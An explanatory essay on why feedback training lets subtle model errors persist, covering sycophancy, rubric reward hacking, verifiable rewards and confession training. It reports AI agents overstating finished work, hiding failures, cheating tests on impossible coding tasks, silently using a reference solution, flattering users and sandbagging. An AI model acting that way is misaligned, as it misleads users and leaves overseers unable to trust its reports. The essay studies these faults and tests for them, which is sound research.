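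The episode is good evidence that a fault can survive feedback and even grow because of it. It is weaker evidence that people failed to detect the fault, because anyone can see that an answer is full of praise. But users can't easily tell whether the praise is deserved. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant would need to know a good deal about business to object, and may not want to.

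OpenAI blamed the problem on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but did not reveal what made up the primary signal, which had restrained the flattery. If much of that signal came from paid raters' comparisons, human feedback both encouraged the flattery and restrained it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish a test that removed the users' ratings and kept the other changes, which would have shown how much the ratings contributed.

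### Work that looks finished

Agents that write code or run experiments can also mislead people by claiming to have done more than they have. In Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that two Anthropic models he worked with, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, often exaggerated their results, played down problems, or stopped early and reported that they had finished. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program could not easily check.

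In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a codebase to async, a style of programming that lets a program switch between jobs while it waits. The model was also supposed to make the code support interruptions and to test its changes. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no support for interruptions and did no testing. The existing tests still passed because they tested code that had not changed. In its summary, the model presented keeping the old functions as a deliberate choice for "backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

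Another time, a model set up some new computers with a script that reported errors, but told Greenblatt only that the job was done. In a third task, the model had to build a set of questions that each required several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the result of an intermediate step, which made them too easy. The model displayed a neatly formatted sample without comment when asked to show some of the data, and found the flaw at once when asked whether there were any problems.

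These faults are mostly omissions, which a reader can find only by comparing the report with the request and the work. Greenblatt also had other AI models review the work, which helped but did not solve the problem. Reviewers sometimes believed a misleading write-up even when told to look for the kind of cheating it concealed. Some attempts that involved cheating achieved less but looked better to the reviewer.

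The models readily admitted these problems when asked, which suggests that they had the relevant information and did not volunteer it. This is weak evidence, however, because the question itself can act as a hint. Greenblatt notes that asking a model to look for issues sometimes led it to assume that there must be one.

Greenblatt warns that this experience is not typical, because it came largely from difficult tasks, often with agents running for long periods without supervision. People who work closely with a model on ordinary programming should see fewer such problems. Greenblatt thinks the models behave as if they were trying to appear successful, but doubts that they deliberately sabotage anything. Greenblatt estimates a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but considers similar faults very likely to persist where even human experts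 often disagree about the quality of the work.

People at AI companies and other users replied to the essay. One company employee stressed that current models do not scheme against their developers or take strategic steps to cover up mistakes, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt mostly agreed, so the disagreement is more about how serious the faults are than about whether they occur. Others attributed the faults to a lack of ability instead of the bad incentives Greenblatt described, or pointed out that employees in large organisations also exaggerate their achievements. But one user reported that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke a test and then called it a "pre-existing failure" without checking. Anthropic claimed in its launch text, reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, that the next model "devises ways to verify its own outputs before reporting back".

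Newer models have shown the same fault. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated these results. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had done weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it.

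### False claims and cheating in tests

Testers can measure this kind of dishonesty by giving a model a task it can't complete, where the right response is to report the obstacle. One Anthropic test uses coding problems with no honest solution and counts how often a model tries to cheat the tests that check its code. The table shows the rates with and without an instruction not to cheat, which *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* takes from Anthropic's document.

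| Model | Cheated, no special instruction | Cheated, told not to | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% | 32.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 17.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% | 12.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 7.5 |

Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per model. If so, the gap between 45.0% and 37.5% is only three attempts and could easily be chance. The fall to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 is too large to dismiss as chance. It also shows that the model could usually avoid cheating when told to, so its default behaviour was not due to a lack of ability.

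*Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, lists faults that a user would have trouble spotting in finished work. The model silently reinterpreted problems, made up input data and cited sources it had not consulted.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a similar test by Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception. GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. It showed no deception on Apollo's other tasks of this kind, so the 29% doesn't measure its general honesty. The model also voiced suspicion of an alignment test in 22.1% of samples across Apollo's tests, which makes its behaviour outside the tests harder to predict.

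OpenAI looked for similar behaviour in more realistic conditions. It had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each continue internal coding sessions with simulated tools, and used an AI monitor to classify the results. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly always in minor ways. For instance, it was more likely to treat existing work as its own.

Models have become much more honest about failed work in at least one test. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic asked models to summarise a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing. Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 3.7% for Opus 4.8, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 6.0% for Mythos 5. A fault that takes some effort to detect therefore need not persist once developers measure it. But Mythos 5 was more likely to present a real bug as a "design decision" than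 to report it, and a reader who accepts that description will not look for a bug.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 covers a wider range of situations. An AI investigator tried to draw out bad behaviour in about 2,900 investigations per model, and an AI judge scored the results for false claims of completion, important omissions and failures to disclose lazy work. Mythos 5 generally did as well as recent Claude models or better on these measures. The judge was Mythos Preview, a model from the same family, so the audit may miss omissions that these models tend to overlook.

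Anthropic also describes individual failures. When asked to search a collection of documents exhaustively, Mythos 5 ran one search, reported that there were no relevant papers and stopped. In another case, a coding agent found the reference solution to its task in the project's history and used it to match what the grader would expect. The task did not forbid this, but the agent's final report did not mention that it had used the reference solution. A user who read only the final reports would have had no reason to suspect either shortcut.

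### Fewer factual errors

Factual errors are the most familiar kind of subtle error, and companies' figures suggest they are becoming rarer. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but because its answers included more claims, they were only 3% less likely to contain an error.

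If an answer makes 10 claims and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the answer has a 40% chance of containing an error. Assuming the 23% figure is a reduction in the share of claims that are wrong, it lowers that chance to about 32%. If the answer also makes a quarter more claims, the chance rises to about 39%. The longer answer may give the reader more true information, but it is barely more likely to be entirely correct.

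The test also underrepresents subtle errors, because it draws on conversations in which a user noticed a mistake and reported it. Improvement on the test shows that the new model makes fewer errors in areas where people catch them, but it gives little evidence about subjects in which users accept false answers without complaint.

A benchmark with known answers can detect errors whether or not users notice them. AA-Omniscience has 6,000 expert-level questions, and its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among responses that are wrong, partly wrong or declined. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*, the rate was 85.53% for GPT-5.5, 49.87% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

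These figures measure how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it can't answer a question in full, not how often it is wrong overall. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right, answers 17 wrongly and declines three has a rate of 85%. Another that gets 40 right, answers 22 wrongly and declines 38 has a rate of about 37%, although it gives more wrong answers. A high rate is still a problem for readers who can't check the answers, because the model seldom signals which ones are guesses.

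OpenAI's figures for a more recent model show a larger improvement, though they changed after publication. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. Early copies gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for the model and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that day the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and OpenAI continued to revise them. The company said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimates. In both versions, the newer model's rate is about a third of its predecessor's or less, which is evidence against the idea that training leaves factual errors untouched.

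### Which stage of training is responsible

A fault in a released model does not reveal where it came from. Overselling is what one would expect if raters reward reports that sound complete, but any grader who can't see the work properly creates the same incentive. Suppose an accepted claim of completion earns 1 point, an honest admission of failure earns nothing, and a false claim loses k points if the grader catches it. If the grader catches a share c of false claims, making one pays on average when

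$$(1-c) - ck > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c < \frac{1}{1+k}$$

Without a penalty, a model can expect to gain from a false claim whenever the grader might miss it. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* rejected 44% of flawed medical answers. A grader who caught false claims at that rate would have to deduct about 1.3 points for each one caught to make honesty score higher on average. The calculation is the same for a person, an AI judge or a set of tests, so the behaviour alone doesn't show which kind of grader led to it.

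The possible sources do predict different patterns, and developers could test each of them.

| Possible source | Where the fault should be most common | A test of this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by people | Answers that people rated without checking | Train matched models with and without these ratings |
| Automatic rewards | Tasks with incomplete tests | Strengthen the tests and leave everything else the same |
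| AI judges | Work that a judge graded mainly from the write-up | Have the judge inspect the work itself |
| Pretraining | The text predictor, before any feedback | Measure the same fault after each stage of training |

Automatic rewards probably explain much of the cheating on code. The impossible tasks resemble training problems that reward a model for passing tests, and a model can learn to cheat on those tests without any rater preferring the result. Digital Applied reports that in coding environments with a high risk of such cheating, about 24% of Anthropic's training episodes showed hidden signs that the model was aware of being graded, and in 6% the model actively exploited this. Mythos 5's copying of a solution from a project's history is a similar case.

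Greenblatt's observations fit this explanation less well, because the overselling was worst where programs could not check the work. The essay attributes the overselling to reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks, where a person or an AI model must do the grading. Developers now use AI judges for much of this grading, so a judge that accepts the claims in a confident write-up may be a more likely cause than a hurried human. Greenblatt's AI reviewers made that mistake. But a judge trained to predict human choices can learn people's preference for confident reports, so the two explanations overlap.

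A limit on length during training may explain some of the early stopping. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Greenblatt suggests that training may have penalised long attempts or cut them off, which made stopping early safer. A developer could test this without using human preference data, by removing the limit.

Models may also learn to oversell their work from pretraining. Much pretraining text was written by people with reasons to present their own work favourably, and a model that imitates their reports could oversell even if it was never rewarded for doing so. The sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured was also present before the models underwent reinforcement learning.

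The GPT-4o update comes closest to a direct test of human feedback, because OpenAI knew what it had changed and saw the behaviour shift. To establish whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal caused the shift, the company would have to train the model again without that signal, and then again with it but without the changes to memory and data. To study overselling, developers could show raters an honest and an exaggerated report on the same unfinished task, first as text only and then alongside the work itself. If raters switched to the honest report after seeing the work, that would suggest they had missed the exaggeration earlier. If they still preferred the exaggerated report, that would suggest they gave honesty little weight.

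### Habits that everyone can see

Released models also have obvious faults. Many readers recognise AI writing from stock phrases, frequent use of the word "delve", lists where a paragraph would do, or sentences that deny one thing to assert another. Greenblatt mentions long lists of everything an agent has done, sometimes with check marks. If feedback reliably removed visible faults, it should have removed these early.

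Stock phrases can survive preference feedback because a rater judges one pair of answers at a time. A stock phrase does little harm in a single answer and may even make it sound more polished. It becomes tiresome when the same reader sees it every day, but no single comparison records the annoyance caused by repetition across answers. Both raters and users may therefore be judging correctly when they let the phrase pass.

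Optimisation then amplifies raters' slight preferences. Suppose raters favour a stock phrase 54.4% of the time, the rate at which they favoured jargon in the data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, and the phrase initially appears in 5% of answers. By the formula for the trained model, its share rises to about 7% if β is 0.5 and about 23% if β is 0.1, which is a looser constraint. At the looser setting, someone who reads 20 answers a week would see the phrase nearly five times a week, up from about once before training.

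Comparisons provide less information about a habit, such as a repeated phrase, once it is common. If a share p of answers contains the phrase, the probability that exactly one answer in a random pair contains it is 2p(1 − p). That is half of all pairs when p is 50%, but fewer than one in ten when p is 95%. In the remaining pairs, both answers contain the phrase or neither does, so even a rater who hates it can seldom vote against it.

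The flattery of the updated GPT-4o was partly a habit of this kind. One warm reply is pleasant, and the users in OpenAI's trial rated the model well. But expert testers, who spend a long time with each model, sensed that something was off. How easily people notice a fault therefore depends on how many answers they see as well as how closely they read each one.

Visible faults can decline when developers measure them across many conversations. Anthropic's audit scores models for needless refusals and for what the company calls a "wet blanket" tone, which is excessively discouraging or moralising. Mythos 5 improved on Mythos Preview in both. Dishonest coding summaries, a much less visible fault, also fell sharply. This suggests that what developers choose to measure may matter as much as what a rater can see in a single answer.

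## Changes to feedback that make subtle errors count

If a change helps raters check answers, and a model trained on their feedback then makes fewer subtle errors, part of the problem was probably that raters hadn't noticed those errors. Most trials give less clear evidence, because some changes also affect how much raters care about errors, and some studies improve the labels without training a model on them.

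### Expert raters

An obvious remedy is to hire raters who know more. In Wu and Aji's experiment, experts penalised major factual errors far more than crowdworkers did. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) similarly compared two groups of raters at the Chinese AI company Baichuan: highly educated in-house raters with several rounds of training, and people hired from the general public. Both groups judged the same 209 pairs of answers, on subjects such as general knowledge and mathematics, and could declare a tie.

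The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In the other 25.5%, one group preferred an answer and the other saw no difference. This is consistent with the trained raters noticing errors that the public missed, but the published figures don't show which group declared the ties. The researchers also had no independent record of which answer was better.

Yan and colleagues then had GPT-4 judge 85 pairs, chosen mainly because the trained raters and the public had disagreed on them. GPT-4 agreed with the trained raters on 64% of these pairs and with the public on 44%. But the sample must have included many pairs on which the two groups agreed. If they had disagreed on every pair, the trained raters would have differed from both the public and GPT-4 on 36% of them, but the published figure is 9%. Yan and colleagues did not train a model on the trained raters'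 labels, so the study shows that the labels differ, but not how they would affect a model.

The main objection to expert raters is their cost. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) reduced the human work by having a language model label every pair first. They then trained a reward model on those labels and looked for pairs where the reward model gave the label little support. People relabelled some of these pairs, the researchers reversed the labels that the reward model contradicted most strongly, and the cycle repeated. On two datasets, this matched the quality of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human work. Models trained on the resulting labels did better than models trained on the full set of human labels.

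The method saves money but does not by itself correct the errors people miss, because the researchers measured label quality by agreement with existing human labels. In HH-RLHF, one of the datasets, Gemini judged about one label in seven to be wrong. A mistake the AI labeller makes consistently can also look like an easy case, so no person would review it. But developers could spend the savings on more careful checking. If people judge only 6.5% of the pairs, the same budget pays for about 15 times as much time on each.

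### Marking each error

Raters can also mark individual errors instead of choosing between whole answers. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on questions that came with passages containing the answers. Workers marked three kinds of error: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent phrases; claims that the passages contradicted or did not support; and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind. For comparison, the same workers chose between pairs of answers, taking into account every error they could find. Each task took about six minutes per question.

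The paper illustrates the difference with a question about whether water boils more quickly at high altitude. The answer begins with the false claim that it takes longer, then correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature there. With overall preference feedback, the whole answer gets a reward of −0.35. With separate marks, the false sentence gets −0.5 for factuality and the true one +0.5, so training can discourage the mistake without discouraging the correct explanation.

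The table shows the results for the trained models, as estimated by the project's own reward models. Human checks of 200 test questions showed a similar pattern.

| Training | Sentences without factual errors | Phrases without irrelevance, repetition or incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.9% | 51.3% |
| Overall preferences | 78.1% | 48.2% |
| Separate marks | 81.6% | 51.3% |

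Overall preferences reduced factual errors and slightly increased the faults that are generally easier to see. We would expect the opposite if people's preferences reflected only conspicuous errors. However, errors were easier to detect in this case because workers had the relevant passages and were told to look for errors.

Separate marks reduced factual errors further, but this doesn't show that workers noticed more errors, since they had the same passages for both tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that the marks gave the model a more specific training signal. The reward model trained on overall preferences predicted new choices correctly only 57.2% of the time, while the one for missing information was right in 70.9% of comparisons. An overall choice can therefore lose information about an error even when the rater noticed and cared about it.

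This method requires someone to decide which kinds of errors to mark, and training may increase the kinds they leave out. When the researchers removed the factuality reward, the estimated share of sentences without factual errors fell from 82.5% to 64.0% on their development questions. When they removed the reward for relevance, answers grew from about 102 to 179 words, as the model copied large parts of the passages.

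### Checking claims against sources

*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) later applied sentence-by-sentence marking to questions from a commercial search engine. The researchers trained a reward model at the Chinese company Tencent to check each sentence against supporting documents and then judge whether it was true. The two judgements can differ. If a document says that the novel *1984* was published in 1949, an answer saying that George Orwell wrote it in 1949 may seem well supported, but he wrote it in 1948.

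For the training data, one person marked whether each sentence matched the documents. A second person then used web searches and reference works to judge whether the sentence was true, and wrote a short reason. About 13% of the sentences were false.

The reward model was still poor at finding false sentences. It scored 0.345 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of false sentences it flagged with the share of flagged sentences that were false. A reward model that rated sentences without the separate source check scored 0.319, and one that rated only whole answers scored 0.256.

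Ma and colleagues then used the reward model to train a 32-billion-parameter language model. They combined the reward model with a preference model that rewarded usefulness by comparing each answer with a good one. The table shows how many answers GPT-4.1 judged entirely correct. For the harder questions, people had given GPT-4.1 examples of wrong answers with the mistakes pointed out.

| Reward used in training | Harder questions, out of 94 | Easier questions, out of 100 |
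|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 66 |
| Preference model | 53 | 76 |
| Source-checking model | 50 | 84 |
| Both | 59 | 86 |

The source check therefore improved the trained model as well as the labels, most clearly on the easier questions. On harder questions, it made little difference by itself, and adding it to the preference model produced only six more correct answers, which could be due to chance. A checker can't reliably correct errors in subjects it doesn't know and its documents don't cover.

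The experiment also shows how a checker can learn to overlook rare errors. A checker that called every sentence correct would be right about 87% of the time. When the researchers trained the reward model further, rewarding it only for correct verdicts, it became worse at finding false sentences. It improved only after they added a reward for catching errors and a penalty for missing them.

### Planting errors in rejected answers

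Developers can avoid having to detect errors by adding them deliberately. In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) took good answers from a public preference dataset and had a language model rewrite each one to include a factual mistake, a logical mistake or an invented claim. They then trained the same model to prefer the originals. No rater had to find the error, because the altered answer was always labeled as the worse one.

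In one example, the user asks whether exams are the best way to measure knowledge, true or false. The original answer begins with "False" and explains that exams are only one method among others, such as course grades, projects and interviews. The altered answer also begins with "False" and lists the same methods, but says that exams are the only valid one. The two answers look almost alike, so training can't favour the better one just because it is longer or better formatted.

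The table compares this method with ordinary training on the same dataset of answers scored by GPT-4. In the truthfulness test, models pick the true answer from options that include common misconceptions.

| Model | Truthfulness: before / ordinary / planted errors | Mathematics: before / ordinary / planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 30.5% / 31.5% / 39.3% | 30.4% / 27.8% / 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.4% / 51.0% / 60.2% | 47.2% / 46.8% / 56.5% |
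| Llama 3 8B | 36.2% / 38.9% / 55.0% | 28.0% / 28.1% / 25.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 51.5% / 52.0% / 52.5% | 50.1% / 50.1% / 53.9% |

Training on planted errors made three of the four models much more truthful, which suggests that unclear labels had limited them. But the largest model hardly improved in truthfulness, and Llama 3 became worse at mathematics. The labels in the ordinary dataset came from an AI model, so the comparison doesn't measure what human raters missed. Picking a true statement from a list is also easier than avoiding false ones in a long answer.

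The presence of errors mattered more than their type. In the 7B model, errors of no particular type raised truthfulness to 55.6%, and a mix of the three types raised it to 60.2%. Answers with many errors helped more than answers with a few, and answers that were almost entirely wrong helped least. The method may therefore work less well for the subtlest mistakes.

This method also can't correct an error in the original answer. One supposedly correct answer says that people in Descartes's time regarded the arrangement of atoms as the foundation of all knowledge, a doubtful historical claim. The altered version replaces the atoms with tiny invisible fairies. Training on this pair discourages the model from mentioning fairies but makes it more likely to repeat the doubtful claim.

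### What verifiable rewards catch and miss

A verifiable reward rejects wrong final answers that raters would accept. Wen and colleagues' models became more accurate when rewarded for answers that were actually correct. This is some of the most direct evidence that better checking improves the trained model.

But the program behind such a reward checks only what its developers wrote it to check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work on mathematics that penalises spurious reasoning steps, because a reward based only on the final answer misses them whenever that answer is correct. Code may also pass its tests without doing what it is meant to do. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider a model that has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so trying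 to trick the grader earns more reward on average.

### Scoring answers with rubrics

Rubrics extend the idea of a check to tasks without a single correct result, such as medical advice. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that an AI judge marks as met:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that a verifiable reward is the special case with one criterion. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical questions, using several kinds of feedback from an AI judge. In the versions shown here, the judge read the rubric, if there was one, and gave a single score, which worked better overall than adding up the weights. The scores shown come from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

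| Information given to the AI judge in training | Trained model's score |
|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer alone produced about two-thirds of the largest gain. This suggests that the judge had been missing errors and caught more of them when it had a good answer to compare against. Models trained with rubrics have an advantage on HealthBench because it also uses rubrics, but their scores on a multiple-choice science test rose too, by up to 7% in relative terms.

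Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same generic criteria for every question, such as "response contains correct information". These worked less well than rubrics written for each question. Telling a judge to care about correctness may make it give errors more weight, but it doesn't help the judge find them.

### How a rubric score can rise while answers get worse

When a rubric adds up points, minor merits can outweigh a serious error. Suppose a rubric for the pasta question gives 1 point for saying pasta needs more time, 0.7 each for mentioning the lower boiling point and the lower air pressure, and 0.3 each for two useful tips. An answer that gets the time wrong but earns every other point scores 2 out of 3, or 67%. A short answer that gets only the time and the boiling point right scores 57%.

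*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this problem in medical advice. After training on such sums, a small model's score on the usual detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physicians' criteria, which test whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for that case, one of which requires that the answer not bury the advice to seek care under other text.

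The researchers had also edited the original model's answers to see what affected the rubric score. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless rewording changed the score by about as much as the deletion, so the rubric barely penalised the omission.

Their remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only if an answer meets all of them. If the pasta rubric gave credit for the time and boiling point only when an answer met both criteria, the false answer's score would fall to 43% and the short correct answer's would stay at 57%. In the medical experiment, grouping criteria and adding conditions that cancel a group's credit raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8. This was still well below the untrained model's 54.1, although the trained model covered more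 of the detailed criteria.

Judges can also give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak and a strong AI judge with a panel of three more capable models. On medical questions, the share of criteria the weak judge had just begun to mark as met that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. For the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical mistakes were accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion and giving credit for a claim that the answer only implied.

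A better judge solved only part of the problem. Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, AI judges without a rubric preferred the original model's answers. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less factually correct, concise and relevant. Most criteria rewarded an answer for including something, which encouraged longer answers with more claims, and a false claim did not lower the score if no criterion covered it. Training seems to have increased subtle errors while the rubric score improved.

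Other work has found the same divergence. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) reports that some aspects of quality decline as the total score rises. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), quality measured independently of the rubric rose at first and then declined while the rubric score kept improving. The paper proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria during training, so that the model can't rely on satisfying a fixed list.

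AI judges can also miss obvious faults. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 artificial conversations, and it identified 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. Training a model on feedback from a judge that rarely detects padding would do little to reduce it.

### Rewarding a model for admitting faults

A model may have information about a fault that its judge missed, and OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to use it. After answering, the model writes a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that gained reward by cheating keeps that reward and earns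 more by admitting the cheating.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it confessed when it did. If it had broken instructions in half of the cases, the same figure would mean that it confessed to about 91% of those violations, compared with about 56% if it had broken them in a tenth of the cases.

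One experiment shows why confessions can help even when the judge is poor. A model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge scoring them was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences whether or not the number was right, and the judge often accepted it. But when the same judge also scored the model's confessions, they became more accurate, until the model reported nearly all of its failures. Barak and colleagues explain that a reported error is easier to verify than to find, so the judge could reward accurate reports of errors it had missed. AI critics help human reviewers for much the same reason.

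Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit that it had failed an objective. Confessions appeared to get worse on a test for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), but most of these cases were borderline because the model admitted giving wrong answers without saying that it did so to avoid a high score.

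Confessions reveal faults but do not prevent them, and OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept. When confessions missed a fault, it was usually because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. A model trained to confess might therefore admit to skipping a check the user asked for, but if it has wrongly learned that pasta cooks faster in Denver, its confession will probably leave that mistake out.
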